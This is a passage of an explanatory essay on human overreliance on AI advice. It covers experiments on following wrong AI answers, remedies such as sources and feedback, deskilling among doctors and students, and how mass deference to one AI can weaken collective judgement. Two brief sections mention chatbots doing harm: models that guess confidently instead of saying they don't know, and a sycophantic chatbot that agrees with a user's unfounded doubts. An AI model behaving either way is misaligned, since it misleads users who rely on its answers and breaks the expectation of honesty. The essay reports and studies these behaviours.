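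In the first experiment, though, following the AI was no worse than working alone, since the AI was right about half the time and people without it were right 46 per cent of the time. The paid participants who received feedback are a clearer case of overreliance. They got 64 per cent right without AI and could learn from the feedback that it often erred, but they still followed 58 per cent of the wrong answers they saw. However, they had only seven questions in which to learn this, and they followed some of the wrong answers before they had any reason to doubt the AI.

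Neither design shows how carefully people considered the AI's answers. Someone who read the explanation closely and missed the flaw looks the same in the data as someone who copied the answer without reading it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes scepticism (realising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). Nearly every study in the review measured reliance, but few directly measured the other two. "Cognitive surrender" is a claim about all three, so the evidence for it is less complete than the follow rates suggest.

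Shaw and Nave also told their online participants not to use other sources, which made checking unusually difficult, and Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether theirs used any. People at home can search the web, but many of Yazan and colleagues' participants never used an ordinary website even when they were free to.

### When the machine guesses

Saying "I don't know" warns others to ask elsewhere. If the AI in the film experiments had said this, participants would have had no wrong answer from it to follow. But models often guess instead. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research by Kalai and colleagues (2025) that attributes this partly to developers optimising models to respond every time. An exam rewards guessing in the same way if it gives no marks for a blank and doesn't penalise mistakes.

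Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer a question correctly. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined to answer. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

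These differences greatly affect how far a user can rely on an answer. Suppose two models can each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. One guesses on 59 per cent of the remaining 300, which adds 177 wrong answers, so about 80 per cent of the answers it gives are right. The other guesses on 4 per cent, which adds 12, so about 98 per cent of its answers are right. If the second model answers at all, the answer is very probably correct. A user of the first model has to work out which fifth of its answers to reject, usually without any sign from the model.

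A low guessing rate doesn't make a model useful by itself, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The rates also come from a test of factual knowledge and may differ for medical or personal advice. But they show that language models don't have to guess often. When a model does answer, hedges that match its internal confidence can help, as they did in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments.

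### Comparing the remedies

A remedy should make people follow wrong advice less often without making them reject good advice. Three teams published results that allow a comparison on both counts.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrate and replace it. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three times out of four. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. To encourage the others to think first, the researchers had them answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

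In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025), 308 people received hard factual questions with an AI's answers. Some answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, or both. The third comparison comes from Shaw and Nave's experiment with payment and feedback.

| Remedy | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Followed the AI when it was right |
|---|---|---|
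| Thinking first (Buçinca and colleagues) | 64% → 48% | about 72% → 67% |
| Explanation (Kim and colleagues) | 78% → 83% | 67% → 78% |
| Sources (Kim and colleagues) | 78% → 68% | 67% → 73% |
| Explanation and sources (Kim and colleagues) | 78% → 77% | 67% → 80% |
| Payment and feedback (Shaw and Nave) | 80% → 58% | 88% → 92% |

The tasks and starting points differ, so the rows don't give an exact ranking. But they show which remedies helped people tell good advice from bad, and which mainly changed how much advice they took.

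#### Answering first

The designs that made people think first reduced overreliance when participants were choosing which ingredient to remove. For the complete task, which also required choosing the best replacement, the reduction was not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, people using these designs still found the right ingredient less often (27 per cent of the time) than people without AI (49 per cent), though more often than people using the ordinary designs (8 per cent).

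The thinking-first designs made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but they led to better choices when the AI was wrong. Together, these results imply that people rejected slightly more of the AI's correct advice. The table's figures for correct advice are calculated from these results and are only approximate.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between answering first, waiting for the machine's advice and clicking to see it, so their experiment can't show that answering first is what helps. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants also answered first, but they still weren't good at spotting bad advice. Answering first gives people an opinion to compare with the machine's, but they also need to know which to believe when the two differ.

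#### Explanations and evidence

In Kim and colleagues' study, explanations made participants more willing to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, and much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When the AI was right and gave no sources, 71 per cent would have asked a follow-up question if it gave no explanation, compared with 28 per cent if it gave one. Explanations seem to make an answer feel complete, but they don't necessarily make it easier to check.

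Some explanations contained clues that the answer was wrong. In one, the answer was that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put only about half of them there. People still accepted 70 per cent of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83 per cent of those with consistent explanations, which suggests that some people notice a contradiction.

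Sources were the only addition in Kim and colleagues' experiment that made people rely more on the AI's right answers and less on its wrong ones. Participants clicked on them only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. The links may have helped the few who read them and made the answers look more credible to everyone else. They led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a chatbot cites a page that doesn't support its claim. The questions were also unusual, because the researchers chose ones that most people get wrong. Without an explanation or sources, participants found the AI's wrong answers more convincing than its right ones.

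People read much more of the evidence when it is on the same page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge an AI's verdicts on eight claims, with two documents of evidence for each claim one click away on the same page. Sixty-four per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants used the AI's verdict 73 per cent of the time when it was right and 36 per cent of the time when it was wrong.

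This is a much larger gap than in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but the evidence may not explain all of it. Every participant had access to the evidence, so there was no group without it for comparison. Participants also didn't have to choose between true and false, because they could reject a verdict without penalty by choosing to "do more research". They did this, or otherwise declined to use the verdict, in about a quarter of the cases where it was right.

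In Warren and colleagues' study, adding an explanation made no significant difference to how much participants relied on the AI, even when the explanation gave the reasons for the AI's uncertainty. But it did make them less likely to open all the documents: 83 per cent did so without an explanation, compared with 55 to 57 per cent with one. Chatbot designers therefore seem better off showing the relevant passage from a source than adding another paragraph of explanation.

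#### A model that declines to answer

A model that declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong gives people fewer errors to detect, and may also change how they treat the answers it does give. Wolczynski and colleagues tested this with 455 people who made eight decisions about personal finance. The AI advised one group every time, while the other group saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions and had instructions explaining that the AI advised only when its input was likely to help.

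In the last two decisions, both groups received advice. Among the 30 per cent of participants who rated their financial expertise highest, 53 per cent of those whose AI had sometimes declined to advise them accepted its advice, compared with 38 per cent of those whose AI had always answered. Among everyone else, acceptance was 68 per cent in the group whose AI had sometimes declined and 73 per cent in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that confident users find it tiring to keep comparing advice with their own opinion, and that they get a break when the AI occasionally declines to answer.

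All the advice in this experiment was sound, so the experiment measures underreliance rather than overreliance. Confident people may accept more good advice from a model that sometimes declines to give advice, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would also accept more bad advice. The AI also declined at random, not when its confidence was low. In the comparison group, it used the same two turns to recommend another good option whatever the participant had chosen, which may have annoyed people whose first choice was already good.

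#### Warnings and prompts to check

Companies can cheaply add a general warning to a chatbot, but the evidence that it works is weak. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no difference to how medical students used its advice on diagnoses. In another, information about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of particular false claims. Telling people where an AI tends to fail looks more promising. In a study by Cabrera and colleagues covering three kinds of task, this helped people find errors and rely on the AI more appropriately.

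Bo and colleagues (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, got a better result with a disclaimer that stayed on the screen. On questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance more than the other remedies they tried, without significantly slowing people down. Highlighting words for which the model's uncertainty was high, or removing its direct answer, reduced overreliance but did not improve appropriate reliance overall, and both took users more time. People's confidence was still a poor guide to whether they had relied on the AI appropriately, because it generally rose more when they had made the wrong decision.

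People who see a warning to check an answer may have no way to check it. Warnings may therefore work better on logic questions, where the reader has all the necessary information, than on medical ones. A warning that appears beside every answer also doesn't help people work out which ones to doubt.

#### Payment and feedback

Payment and feedback produced the largest fall in overreliance in the table, and people also followed slightly more good advice. Marcoccia and colleagues' results suggest that money has some effect even without feedback, since it raised the share of correct answers among people with AI by 5 to 7 points in each of three experiments. Their AI was almost always wrong, though, so they couldn't measure whether money also made people reject good advice. They also cite Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), who found that holding people accountable for accuracy reduced automation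 bias. These findings qualify Parasuraman and Manzey's pessimism about training and instructions, because people can do better when they have a reason to.

Outside the laboratory, people often already have a strong reason to be right. Winters had much more at stake than 20 cents when he asked ChatGPT about his dizzy spells. He lacked feedback, because a patient may not find out that advice was wrong until it has done harm. Organisations can provide some. A clinic could regularly show its doctors past cases in which they followed or overruled the AI, along with the diagnosis that later proved correct. The doctors would learn when the AI tends to fail and when they were wrong to overrule it.

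### What European law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act explicitly addresses automation bias in high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, stop them, and remain aware of the risk of automation bias.

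These duties don't apply yet. The EU planned to introduce most of them in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Article 14 usually won't cover someone who asks a general chatbot for advice at home.

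Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard on its own if Parasuraman and Manzey are right that instructions don't prevent it. The power to override the machine is more useful, but only if overseers can tell when to use it. The experiments suggest that they need evidence they can inspect and feedback on their past decisions. For systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, Article 14 generally also requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This should catch some mistakes, but fewer than two independent checks would, because both people start from the machine's suggestion.

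## What deferring does to a person's own judgement

Overseers can catch a machine's mistakes only if they can still judge the question themselves, and regular deference might weaken that ability. For example, a driver who has followed a satnav for years may lose skill, becoming worse at finding her way without it. She may lack understanding, knowing the best route to work but not why it is the best. She may also lose some agency over her beliefs, if she goes on believing that route is the best until the satnav shows a different one, instead of revising the belief herself.

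Each loss requires different evidence. To show a loss of skill, researchers have to test people without the machine and compare them with their earlier selves or with people who never used it. A lack of understanding shows up when people give right answers but can't explain them or adapt them to a changed case. To show a loss of agency, researchers would have to follow people for months and see whether they reconsider their beliefs when the evidence changes and no machine prompts them. Nearly all the research so far is about skill.

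### Doctors who work with AI and without it

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

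In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before they started using AI and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over so many years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off, which would be a lapse of attention more than a loss of skill.

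The fall may also have had nothing to do with AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. The researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the two groups of patients probably remain. She also points out that the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and doctors in a busier clinic may have hurried. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as would be expected if those earlier rates were partly luck.

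A later Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Its detection rates count patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so they are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

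| Doctors | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only statistically significant change in Norway was the rise among inexperienced doctors while they had AI. Pedersen and colleagues note that when researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If both results are right, the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. But the Norwegian beginners gained experience over about two years, which could hide a loss, and some did very few examinations in the last phase.

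Budzyń's figures also suggest that the benefit of AI is hard to measure. In the months after AI was introduced, Polish doctors found adenomas more often with it than without it, but both rates were below the rate before its introduction. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some trials overstate the benefit of AI because they compare it with doctors whose unaided work has already suffered. Zhou replies that this depends on whether the doctors in each trial's unaided group had been using AI, which someone would have to check trial by trial. The patients or working conditions may also have changed, which could explain the low rate with AI.

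I would treat the Polish result as a reason to run better studies rather than as proof of harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* likewise calls it a "signal". There is also a little evidence that training with AI helps beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with AI went on to do better colonoscopies on their own, though they studied only six doctors.

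### Students who practise with a chatbot

A student who defers to AI may never acquire the skills that an experienced doctor already has. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each session, pupils practised maths problems and then took an exam without any help. During practice, some had a plain chatbot running GPT-4, some had a tutor version that used teachers' guidance and gave hints instead of answers, and the rest had only their notes and textbook.

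Pupils with the plain chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than those without AI, but 17 per cent worse in the exam. Pupils with the tutor, the safer design, did 127 per cent better in practice but only about as well in the exam as those without AI. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, pupils often asked the plain chatbot for solutions and copied them, but didn't think they had learned less.

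The effect may be larger over longer periods. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, used 30 months of records for 26,811 secondary pupils in one Chinese county. After six months of using AI, pupils scored 18 per cent higher on homework and spent 45 minutes on each assignment instead of 64, but they scored 20 per cent lower in monthly closed-book exams. Entrance exam scores fell by about as much over two years. About four in five AI users finished their homework so quickly, and with such good marks, that they were probably having the AI do it. Exam scores fell little among those who still spent as long on homework as pupils without AI.

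These losses are large enough to deserve some suspicion. The fall in monthly exams is 1.4 standard deviations, which on a bell curve would take an average pupil below about 92 per cent of the others. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging over many subjects makes the figure look bigger, and that it is about half as large within a single subject. That would still take the pupil below about three-quarters of the others. Pupils also chose when to start using AI and reported the date from memory or from their accounts. If some started because they were losing interest in school, their marks would have fallen anyway.

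Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues' *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of an online maths platform, avoids much of this problem by comparing kinds of question instead of kinds of pupil. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time practising problems written in words, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, than problems with graphs, which are not. In supervised tests, their results on the word problems then fell relative to their results on the graph problems.

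In the AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford found that only 52 of the 1,686 papers in their collection could test cause and effect, 42 of them on AI that students use. Students tended to learn more when they used AI to explain things or guide their practice than when they had it produce the work, but neither use helped consistently. The difference resembles the one between being persuaded by AI and deferring to it, because a student who asks for an explanation gets reasons as well as an answer.

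Two experiments in the review complicate this picture. In one, 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical subject with AI or with traditional resources. Those with AI knew more at the end and a week later, and their gains lasted better if they had used it for explanations rather than to draft their essays. But the students chose how to use it, so this difference may be because more motivated students chose explanations. In the other experiment, 199 students learned more from a chatbot that gave the answer and an explanation straight away than from one that began with hints, the opposite of what the Turkish results would suggest. Whether students think about the answer may therefore matter more than whether it is withheld.

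Walker and colleagues found no evidence on whether gains from AI last beyond the short term. All 39 overviews of AI in education reached favourable conclusions, but Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports an audit that found serious flaws in this kind of research.

### Less effort in the brain

In *Your brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues recorded people's electrical brain activity while they wrote essays. Zhou reports that those who used ChatGPT had the lowest neural engagement. The ChatGPT users also struggled afterwards with recall and originality, according to *Learning Impacts*, an online summary of research on AI and learning.

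The study had only 54 participants, split into groups, so a few unusual people could have shifted a group's average. Its measures are a bigger problem. People who have a machine write an essay for them will do less mental work on it, and will remember less of it because they didn't compose it. Neither result shows that they think less well afterwards. A better test is to have people write something new without the AI. The 211 undergraduates in Walker and colleagues' review did this, and the essays of those who had used AI earlier were no worse overall and somewhat better in style and clarity.

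### True beliefs without the reasons

Deferring can improve a person's answers while reducing their understanding. In *Dangers of deference* (2022), TsviBT argues that a borrowed opinion lacks the detail that produced it, so the borrower can't use it well to decide what to do or revise it correctly when new evidence arrives. The essay is about deferring to people, but the argument applies equally to AI.

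Suppose a chatbot tells a tired woman, correctly, that her blood test shows iron deficiency, and she starts taking iron tablets. Two weeks later her stools turn black. The tablets often cause this, and it is harmless. But black stools can also come from bleeding in the stomach, and slow bleeding is a common cause of iron deficiency. Someone who understood the diagnosis would know that something must have caused the deficiency, that it could be bleeding, and that the new symptom might therefore be urgent.

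The woman knows only that she lacks iron. Her belief is still true, but she can't tell from it whether the new symptom is a side effect of the treatment or a sign of what made her ill. She may not connect the symptom with her lack of iron.

TsviBT adds that deferring gives people less reason to look for information. If the woman will accept whatever the chatbot concludes, her own observations seem unnecessary, and she may stop making them. But the chatbot can't see her symptoms and depends on her to report them.

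However, she can tell the chatbot about the black stools and have a new answer within seconds, and that answer will probably be better than anything she could work out from a medical textbook. Asking again largely makes up for not understanding the diagnosis, but it fails when she doesn't realise that a change is worth mentioning. A careful adviser can reduce that risk by giving her the warning signs along with the diagnosis, so that she has a little of the reasoning as well as the conclusion. She can also ask how the illness works, which is close to what TsviBT calls deferring "inquisitively", or taking an opinion as a challenge to investigate.

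A few small experiments show AI users doing good work that they don't fully understand. Walker and colleagues describe one with 24 Canadian students, in which beginners who got ChatGPT to write complete programs did well on the task but showed limited understanding of the result. *Learning Impacts* describes an Anthropic trial in which 52 software developers learned to use an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Those with AI scored 50 per cent on a comprehension test, compared with 67 per cent for those without it.

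None of this directly tests TsviBT's claim about new evidence. Researchers could test it by giving two groups the same correct diagnosis, explaining it to only one group, and then comparing how each responds to a new symptom.

### Who revises the belief

The woman might understand her illness well and still let the chatbot decide when she should change her mind. She would then lose some of her epistemic agency, the control people have over how they form and revise their beliefs. In *AI and Epistemic Agency* (2025), the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argues that AI can make this control harder to exercise without taking it away.

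His example, which he adapts from another philosopher, is Claire, who grew up among racists and believes that white people are superior. She learns that there is no scientific evidence for this and wants to stop believing it. Coeckelbergh describes three ways in which AI could hinder her:

- **Manipulation:** political groups use AI to work out who is receptive and send her racist propaganda.
- **Epistemic bubbles:** the systems that choose what she sees online leave out people who disagree, perhaps without anybody intending it.
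- **Statistics by default:** AI readily shows her that skin colour and success go together in her society, but not what causes this, and she takes the correlation as support for her old belief.

Claire remains free to change her mind in all three cases. But giving up the belief takes effort, and keeping it doesn't. Coeckelbergh compares this to a supermarket that steers shoppers by putting some products where they will see them first. The belief is also part of who she is, so if she tries to give it up, she is trying to become a different person as well as to correct a mistake.

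Most of this is about social media, and a chatbot could affect Claire differently. She can ask it for the best evidence against her belief and for an explanation of the correlation that doesn't involve race, and get both immediately, which makes the belief easier to revise. But a sycophantic chatbot may tell her that her doubts about the science are reasonable. The effect depends on the model and on how she asks, so Coeckelbergh's argument doesn't show that chatbots reduce agency in general.

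A person can also lose agency and end up with better beliefs. Suppose Claire drops her racism only because a chatbot told her to. She is now right about something important, but another chatbot could talk her back into racism just as easily. If she had weighed the evidence herself, she would have reasons to give in reply. Still, she chose to ask, and Coeckelbergh himself doesn't want people to question all their beliefs all the time.

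His argument is philosophical, and there is little evidence for or against it. The closest may come from Sharma and colleagues' study, in which some users regretted sending messages Claude had written. Their regret suggests that they had let Claude make a decision they wanted to make themselves. But people also regret following a friend's advice, and nobody knows how many other users were glad they had asked Claude.

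### What people can afford to lose

Most people with a phone have stopped doing long division or planning routes on a paper map, and few of them want to go back. They were willing to get worse at both because the machines were cheap and nearly always right. People depended on experts long before computers, and TsviBT agrees that this often makes sense. A patient who defers to a dermatologist about a mole loses no skill, since she never had any in dermatology. She can spend the years she would have needed to learn dermatology on something she does better.

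This is a strong case, but it assumes that people put the time they save to good use. The Chinese pupils saved 19 minutes on each assignment, but whatever they did with that time didn't make up for the lost practice when they took their exams. The homework was only worth doing for what it taught them. An accountant who saves 19 minutes on a tax return doesn't lose that benefit unless she is still learning the job.

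The comparison with calculators is also limited because chatbots are wrong more often, and their mistakes are harder to predict and spot. Someone who has forgotten long division can still see that a total of $400 for two coffees is wrong. Bastani and colleagues argue that people who use AI at work have to check its output because its abilities are so uneven, but they may lack the expertise to do so if they never learned the underlying skill.

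Losing a skill therefore matters if people need it to check the machine or to work without the machine. Working without it is the simpler case. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28 per cent of patients before they start using AI. With AI they find them in 34 per cent, but their rate without it drops to 22 per cent. If the software is always available, patients are better off. If it is available for only half of the examinations, the average is 28 per cent again and patients gain nothing overall. Pilots face a similar problem when the autopilot fails, and Bastani and colleagues report that America's aviation regulator has advised pilots to use it less for this reason.

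That calculation assumes that the rate with AI stays at 34 per cent while the doctors' own skill fades. If they need that skill to notice what the software misses, the rate with AI will fall too, and making the software more widely available won't solve the problem. In Poland, doctors using AI found fewer adenomas than they had before its introduction. If AI caused that whole decline, which is doubtful, patients would have been better off without it, even if doctors had always used it.

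Drivers need navigation skills mostly when they have no satnav, and they can usually see for themselves when it has sent them to a closed road. Reading scans, writing software and judging legal arguments are different, because checking the AI's work takes much the same skill as doing the work unaided. Experts in these fields therefore have a good reason to keep practising without AI and to let beginners learn the basics before they use it. Experts may keep their skills by looking out for exceptions, as Lange hopes, but these studies don't test that.

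People are unlikely to notice on their own that a skill is fading. Bastani's pupils didn't realise that the chatbot had set them back, even though they took an exam straight afterwards. A hospital can find out by regularly measuring its doctors' work with the software off, as the Polish and Norwegian researchers did. Someone who consults a chatbot at home could write down their own answer before asking, and check over the months whether those answers are getting worse. This only works for questions where they will eventually learn the correct answer.

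## What widespread deferring does to collective judgement

A doctor who loses skill by relying on software puts her own patients at risk. When most doctors rely on the same software, or most voters ask the same chatbot, many of them also make the same mistakes. Deferring can therefore make a group less accurate as a whole even when it makes each member more accurate.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

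The mathematics behind this goes back to 1785, when the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet studied groups that decide a yes-or-no question by majority vote, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) lists the main assumptions of his jury theorem. Every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and voters' errors are independent, so one voter's being wrong doesn't make another more likely to be wrong. Under these conditions, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100 per cent as the group grows.

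If 101 people vote independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, about 61 of them will vote correctly on average. A majority needs only 51, so the group is wrong only when the number of correct votes falls at least ten below average. This happens about 2 per cent of the time, so the group is right about 98 per cent of the time, even though each member is right only 60 per cent of the time.

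This result depends on the voters judging independently. If all 101 voters copied their answer from the same newspaper, their votes would contain no more information than the newspaper's answer.

### One AI for 101 voters

If these voters all adopt the answers of an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, each voter's accuracy rises from 60 to 90 per cent, but the group's accuracy falls from 98 to 90 per cent because everyone is now wrong on the same tenth of the questions. The table shows what happens when only some voters defer and the rest vote independently.

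| Voters who defer | Average accuracy of a voter | Majority right when the AI is wrong | Majority right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 98% | 98% |
| 10 | 63% | 81% | 98% |
| 20 | 66% | 33% | 93% |
| 30 | 69% | 3% | 90% |
| 101 | 90% | 0% | 90% |

When 10 people defer, the group loses almost nothing, because the votes they add when the AI is right make up for the harm they do when it is wrong. When 30 defer, the other 71 need 51 correct votes to outvote the AI when it is wrong, but on average they cast only about 43. The group is then almost as dependent on the AI as if everyone had deferred.

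In a very large group whose members are right 60 per cent of the time on their own, if more than one voter in six defers to an AI, the majority is wrong nearly every time the AI is. Adding more voters does not help. When exactly one in six defers and the AI is wrong, correct votes from the other five-sixths make up half the total. *Are good leaders truly good?* (Cato and Inoue, 2022) notes that the threshold is only 9 per cent for voters who are right 55 per cent of the time.

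If everyone defers, the group gains only when the AI is more accurate than the group, which is right 98 per cent of the time on its own. An AI can be far more accurate than any single voter and still fall short of that. The threshold is lower for small groups, because 11 such voters together are right about 75 per cent of the time, and it takes about 41 to reach 90 per cent. A family or a small committee could therefore do better by copying this AI, while a large electorate would do worse.

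Cato and Inoue conclude from the same mathematics that a reliable opinion leader can, paradoxically, be worse for a democracy than an unreliable one, because people ignore the unreliable one. In their example, the majority's accuracy cannot approach 100 per cent if a fifth of voters follow a leader who is right 80 per cent of the time, but it can if a twentieth follow a leader who is right 60 per cent of the time.

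The paradox disappears if the group counts the AI's opinion and everyone still votes on their own judgement. Suppose all 101 people do so and the AI gets six votes, roughly the weight its accuracy justifies (ln 9 / ln 1.5, or about 5.4 of these voters). The majority is then right about 99 per cent of the time, slightly more often than without the AI. So the AI's advice helps the group, and the damage comes from losing the voters' separate judgements.

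No individual has much reason to prevent that loss, because each person's own judgement was valuable mainly to the group. Someone who only wants to be right herself should copy the AI, since it is right far more often than she is.

### How independent people are without AI

The figure of 98 per cent is too high for real voters, because they read the same news, went to similar schools and fall for the same mistakes. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that independence and competence are in tension, partly because people usually become competent by learning from sources that others also use. They think the conclusion that huge groups are infallible comes from unjustified premises, but they defend the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable.

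Suppose instead that each voter is right 70 per cent of the time on four-fifths of the questions, but on the other fifth a popular misconception leaves only 20 per cent of voters right. Average individual accuracy is still 60 per cent. The majority is nearly always right on the ordinary questions and almost never right on the misleading ones, so it is right about 80 per cent of the time overall. An AI that is right 90 per cent of the time would improve this group's accuracy even if everyone copied it. Whether mass deference does harm therefore depends on how much people's errors already overlap, which is likely to differ from one subject to another.

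People also talk to one another, which can spread one person's knowledge or mistakes. In *The problem of graceful deference*, TsviBT says that many people working to reduce the risks of AI deferred to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on strategy. TsviBT thinks they put too much effort into technical research as a result, and too little into convincing people not to build dangerous AI. Outsiders saw a consensus, though much of it was people repeating Yudkowsky's opinion.

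TsviBT's remedy is for people to say when they are deferring. If a committee member says "I think so mainly because the chatbot does", the others can count the chatbot's opinion only once and examine its reasons. A commenter objected that people who were devoting their careers to the subject could have formed their own views instead. That is reasonable advice for specialists, but most people can't form their own views on most questions, so it helps if they say whom they are deferring to.

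Without such openness, the dependence can be hard to detect. Karge shows that when an opinion leader is exactly as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is the square of the probability that a voter follows the leader. If that probability is one in six, the correlation is less than 0.03. A pollster comparing pairs of voters might dismiss such a small correlation, but it is enough to bring a large group of our 60-per-cent voters to the turning point.

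A group also cannot restore independence just by having its members consult different chatbots. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) cites research by Kim and colleagues, who found that language models frequently agree on the same wrong answer. The AI advisers in Tsuchiya and Baba's panels had a similar weakness because they had all learned from the same cases.

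### Whether opinions are converging

The clearest evidence of convergence is in people's writing. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) note in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* that participants in Kosmyna's study wrote more similar essays when they used ChatGPT. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) cite other research in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that found a loss of diversity across groups, including work by Anderson and colleagues (2024) on how people come up with creative ideas.

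People can borrow a chatbot's phrases without adopting its opinions, so similar essays don't prove that the writers hold similar beliefs. But in a 2023 study by Jakesch and colleagues, which Acemoglu and colleagues also cite, writing with an AI's help significantly affected people's opinions.

Convergence can improve collective judgement. If a thousand pupils stop disagreeing about the capital of Australia because a chatbot has told them all it is Canberra, their opinions become less diverse but more accurate. A sycophantic chatbot could instead keep its users' opinions apart by agreeing with each of them.

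Convergence is more worrying when people and AI learn from each other. A model that learns from slightly biased human judgements may exaggerate the bias, and people who consult the model may then become more biased themselves. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot (2024) found that people and AI can amplify bias in this way when they interact. Qiu and colleagues caution that experiments of this kind use artificial tasks, such as sorting images into two categories, which are unlike most conversations with a chatbot.

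Three models project where such processes could lead over many years. Their results follow from their assumptions, so the main question is how well those assumptions describe people.

### Peterson's knowledge collapse

*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reports that Peterson uses the term "knowledge collapse" for a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to people. Peterson assumes that language models tend to repeat common views and leave out rarer ones, and that asking a model is easier than searching a library. Peterson argues that people who ask a model therefore encounter fewer of the rarer views. When they write, they pass on what the model gave them, and later readers and models learn from that writing.

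Suppose 50 of 1,000 articles about an illness mention an old remedy that suits a few patients. Half of the next 1,000 articles rely on a chatbot that leaves the remedy out, and the other half mention it as often as the previous 1,000 did. The remedy then appears in 25 of the new articles, and after another round like this, in about 12. The old articles still exist, but fewer people know there is a remedy to look for.

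This can happen even if people write every word themselves. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a journalist who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films ever made and then writes the article unaided. Software that detects AI-written text would not flag the article, even though the model chose the films. The paper notes that journalists who rely on Google's top results cause a similar narrowing, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

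The conclusion depends on the assumption that people stop at the first answer. Someone who asks a chatbot for alternatives can find an obscure remedy they would never have found in a library. The number of different models also matters, and *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues that variety among them reduces the danger.

In Rogers' paradox, a puzzle from research on social learning, copying other people spreads because it takes little effort, but copiers gather no new information. As they become more common, the information they copy goes out of date, until copying works no better than learning for oneself. The population is then no better off than if nobody could copy.

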